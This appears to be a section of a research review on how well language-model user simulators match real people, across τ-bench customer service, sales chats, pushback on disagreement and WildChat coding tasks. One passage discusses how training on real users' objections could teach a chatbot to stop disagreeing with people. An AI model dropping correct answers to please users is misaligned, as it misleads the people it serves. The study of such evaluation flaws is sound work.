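
### Do simulated comments pass for human ones?

To check the quality of their simulator's comments, Ai and colleagues hired professional annotators to write feedback on 200 tasks. Nine other people, mostly students, then compared the human and simulated comments, with three of them judging each pair.

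| Question | Chose the simulated comment | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more natural? | 50.0% | 0.093 |
| Which is more relevant? | 59.5% | 0.380 |
| Which is more like a real user's, overall? | 59.0% | 0.273 |

Neither a win rate above 50% for the simulator nor low agreement between the judges is good evidence that people can't tell the comments apart, though Ai and colleagues count either as a sign of this. Every judge might recognise every simulated comment by its polish, but disagree about whether polish sounds natural or stiff. If half of them always chose the simulated comment and half always chose the human one, the simulator would win 50% of the time and agreement (kappa) would be about 0, which is almost exactly the result for naturalness.

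A win rate of 59% counts against the claim, because comments that judges couldn't tell apart would win about half the time on every question. On the overall question, the published figures imply that two judges agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 52% by chance. The judges were therefore responding to some real difference, which favoured the simulator more often than not.

That difference may be one of thoroughness. The relevance question favoured specific and valuable guidance, which is easier to write with the gold label available. The human comments also came from paid writers following the task's evaluation criteria, not from people who needed the answer, so at best the test shows that simulated comments read like those of a hired reviewer.

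### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which people did the simulator's whole job. They used τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that handle customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agent can look up and change bookings or orders in a database and has to follow the company's policies. A language model normally plays the customer and is given instructions, such as to return an air purifier. The researchers instead had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people doing each task. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

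The table shows how closely some of the simulators resembled people on the researchers' 100-point index, described earlier.

| Customer | Score |
|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (the best simulator) | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.2 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to simulate users | 46.9 |

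More capable models were not reliably better at this. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Real customers wrote less than GPT-4o did when it played the customer, and they gave information only when the agent asked for it. In a task about an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode. One person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish the task, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were also blunter about mistakes. In one airline task, a person shown the wrong booking wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right booking number and told the agent to add three bags to the doubtful booking anyway.

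Such customers are easier to serve. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% with the easiest one.

Describing real customers in the prompt can make simulated users more realistic in some ways and less so in others. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, sound unsure at times and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was only one prompt, so a different one might do better.

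### Were the customers satisfied?

After each conversation, people rated the agent in a survey, and GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey. GPT-5.1 rated the experience more favourably than people did. When asked whether the agent seemed human-like (no, partially or yes), it answered 1.11 steps higher on average, and it overrated the agent's general performance by 18% of the scale. The gap in human-likeness may come partly from the website, which showed people the agent's intermediate steps and made some of its replies look long-winded. GPT-5.1 was slightly harsher than people about whether the task had succeeded, by 0.15 steps on a five-option question.

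τ-bench has its own verdict, which comes from a gold label. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the final database matches the one on file, and 0 if it doesn't. This verdict had little to do with what the customers reported. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a 1. They therefore reported success about as often when the check failed as when it passed. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were also nearly the same in both groups.

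Correct refusals probably explain some of the disagreement. If the airline's policy forbids a change, the agent should refuse and leave the database alone. It then earns a reward of 1, but the customer doesn't get the change. Of the conversations that people described as blocked by policy, 81% passed the check.

Customers' own mistakes may explain more of it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers from the retail half of the benchmark. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. Someone who overlooks one of two exchanges on the instruction sheet may leave satisfied, but the conversation counts as a failure because the database doesn't match the gold label. It wouldn't be a failure in real life, where customers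 have no instruction sheet.

The gold labels are also doubtful. Zhou and colleagues note that later audits by Zhu and others (2025) found problems with the tasks and the reward in this version of τ-bench. Faulty labels make the reward less trustworthy, but they matter less for the comparison between people and simulators, because both did the same tasks.

This doesn't make customers' verdicts more accurate than the database check, because a customer can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has sent the refund to the wrong card. The check measures whether the agent did what the task's author intended, while the survey measures the customer's satisfaction. A learner would therefore learn almost nothing about how satisfied customers were from feedback simulated from the final database.

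### Which people does the simulator resemble?

Zhou and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with more varied groups of people. They recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English in the United States, and people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

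The researchers chose the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. They took three tasks with no successes, three with one, and so on up to five, so the simulated success rate averages 50% by design.

| Customers | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
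| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The simulation predicted the White American group's average success rate almost exactly but overestimated the Black American group's by more than ten points. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the older Black group had only 22 people. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would not find out that the agent served some people much worse than others.

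Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, where the agent succeeded 0% of the time with simulated customers and 30.8% with Americans. The way they chose these tasks exaggerates the difference. They picked tasks where all five simulated attempts had failed, then calculated the simulated success rate from those same attempts. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so new simulated attempts would probably have given a rate above 0%.

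An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that upgraded its simulator between two tests could mistake the difference for an improvement in its agent.

### Customers who lose interest

Everyone in these experiments was role-playing. Someone told to return an air purifier has little reason to lose interest halfway, so role-play can't show whether simulated customers give up when real ones would. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations in which people were deciding whether to spend their own money. An AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service had talked to parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

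Chen cut off 374 of these conversations at up to three points each and had Claude write the parent's next message from the real conversation up to that point. A language model then sorted the real and simulated messages into five stages by how close the parent seemed to buying. The table shows three of those stages for parents who never paid.

| Stage | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
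| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The simulator made both eventual buyers and non-buyers more deliberative than the real parents, though it distorted the non-buyers more. For example, where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" Among buyers, the share of messages at the considering stage rose from 33.7% to 46.6%. Chen reports that the simulator reproduced buyers almost exactly because their average stage hardly changed, but the average hides this rise because other shifts cancelled it out.

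Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, or not reply at all. If each stage counts as one point, simulated non-buyers had been 0.40 points too keen before this instruction, and simulated buyers 0.09 points too keen. With the instruction, non-buyers were 0.10 points too keen and buyers were 0.19 points too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, because the simulator still couldn't identify who should walk away.

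Even a perfect simulator would fail that standard. Suppose that after identical conversations, half of the parents write "busy" and never pay, while the other half ask about the price and do pay. A perfect simulator would also write "busy" half the time, but it couldn't match its replies to individual parents because their conversations were identical. It would therefore seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers. The instructed simulator showed this pattern, and its average error across all parents was only 0.04 points. It may be considerably better than Chen suggests, though we can't tell from his data how much of the remaining gap was avoidable.

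His result on sales tactics doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on who later paid. After a sales pitch, 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones were at the considering stage. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. The original simulator exaggerated the effect of a pitch, so an agent that learned from its reactions would pitch too often.

### Reacting to the facts instead of the disagreement

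Huang looked at a different reaction, whether users object when a chatbot disagrees with them. Real users pushed back more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, while his main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back equally often after both. But Luna's objections depended much more than real users' did on whether the chatbot's position was correct, as judged by another language model.

| What the chatbot did | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
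|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct claim | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect claim | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever while the hole evaporates in a finite time. The chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, playing that user, instead explained why the argument was wrong. Luna had no gold label, so the knowledge must have come from its training. Huang compares this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty experts have in imagining not knowing something.

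The contrast may be less sharp than it appears in the table. The judge of correctness came from the same family of models as Luna, so "incorrect" partly means contrary to what those models have learned. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged about 150 of the challenges instead, both Luna and real users pushed back roughly twice as often on incorrect challenges as on correct ones (50% versus 25% for Luna, and 27% versus 14% for real users).

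Luna's habit of objecting mainly to errors could hide a serious risk in training chatbots on users' objections. Real users objected to correct challenges nearly as often as to incorrect ones, so a chatbot that learned from them might learn to stop disagreeing with people, while one that learned from Luna would mainly learn to avoid mistakes. Huang raises a related problem with tests of whether chatbots give in to pressure, since such a simulated user doesn't test whether a chatbot will stand by a correct answer.

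Other simulators came closer to real users. Huang ran the three Claude models on only about 200 conversations, so their figures are less certain.

| User | Pushback after a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
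| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Sonnet and Opus responded to disagreement at least as strongly as people did, but pushed back more than twice as often overall. Haiku was closest to the real level of pushback. A team that chose Opus to study how a change in its chatbot affects users could still greatly overestimate complaints.

Huang tried two ways of fixing Luna. He first added three real users' replies from similar conversations to the prompt. Luna's pushback fell to about 24%, closer to the human level, but Luna still pushed back as often after endorsements as after challenges. The examples seem to have helped Luna match how often people object, but not when they do.

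He then told Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed. On 360 conversations, this produced a difference of 12 points between challenges and endorsements, compared with 10 for real users. Most of the improvement came from Luna correcting the character it was playing less often. Its pushback after endorsements of incorrect claims fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, but after incorrect challenges it fell only from 53.7% to 52.0%. The prompt had also named the behaviour Huang was measuring, so Luna may have followed instructions without becoming any more like a user.

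Huang cites a more favourable result from *PRISM-X* (Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on personalised fine-tuning in which participants and their simulated twins showed similar slopes. This means that the two groups' responses changed by similar amounts, whether or not they started from the same level. Together with the Claude results, this suggests that some simulators can achieve effect match, and it supports Huang's advice to measure effect match for each simulator.

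### Do simulated users vary as much as real ones?

In May 2026, Mehri and colleagues compared the habits of 24 simulators with those of real users in WildChat, which Huang also used. They extracted the user's goal from 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had each simulator pursue the same goals with a chatbot. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and simulated behaviour. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to a maximum of 0.69.

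| User | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

(UserLM-8b's training data included WildChat, which may flatter its scores.)

HumanLM-opinion was among the best simulators in these coding results but came last in the customer-service results above. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did far better on coding than on customer service. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence that a simulator will be reliable on another.

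On coding tasks, Gemini reproduced some demanding behaviour, such as rejecting a solution and asking for an alternative. It rarely reproduced the terse, businesslike messages of many real users, and it added greetings, thanks and farewells that they seldom wrote. A difference in the assistants may explain some of the thanks. The real users had talked to ChatGPT, mostly older versions, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, a 2026 model that probably gave better answers. The comparison between real users doesn't include this difference, so the gap in the table overstates how unrealistic the simulators are.

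The simulators were often more similar to one another than to people. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, which no simulator achieved against real users. Repeating an experiment with a second simulator is therefore a weak check, since both may be unrealistic in the same ways. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation helped a little, lowering the divergence from real users on coding to 0.226.

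### Training on real reactions

Prompts alone have not made simulators behave like people, so some researchers train them on real conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) trains Google's Gemma 3 models on about 130,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting simulators produce a private thought and a rating before each message. The researchers restricted the thoughts to things a user could notice, such as an ignored instruction, and excluded judgements that would need knowledge the user lacks, which directly addresses the examiner problem.

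The messages in the training data came from real WildChat users, but those users never rated anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred their thoughts and ratings by reading each conversation, including the user's next message.

The next table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for how well different versions predicted when real users would criticise the chatbot. A simulator that complained at every turn would score 54.

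| Model size | Prompted only | Trained on messages | Trained on messages, thoughts and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 57.3 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| 12 billion | 67.1 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| 27 billion | 72.4 | 73.8 | 69.9 |

Training on real messages helped the small models a lot and the largest one only slightly. Adding private thoughts and ratings made the predictions somewhat worse at every size, apparently because the simulators became less likely to criticise. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 79.0, with only a prompt. But Gemini also classified which real and simulated messages counted as criticism, which may have given its own simulations an advantage.

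A better test compared the simulated ratings with those that human users gave the chatbot after 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.30 with prompting and 0.40 after training on messages, thoughts and ratings. For the largest model, it was 0.34 and 0.38, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the best of these simulators gives only a rough idea of how satisfied a particular user was.

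The researchers then used the simulators to train a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested it on requests with checklists of requirements. It met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 40.5% after learning from the ratings of a prompted 4-billion-parameter simulator, and 41.4% after learning from the ratings of the trained version. So the more realistic simulator produced a chatbot that scored about one percentage point higher. Gemini marked the checklists, and no users compared the two chatbots.
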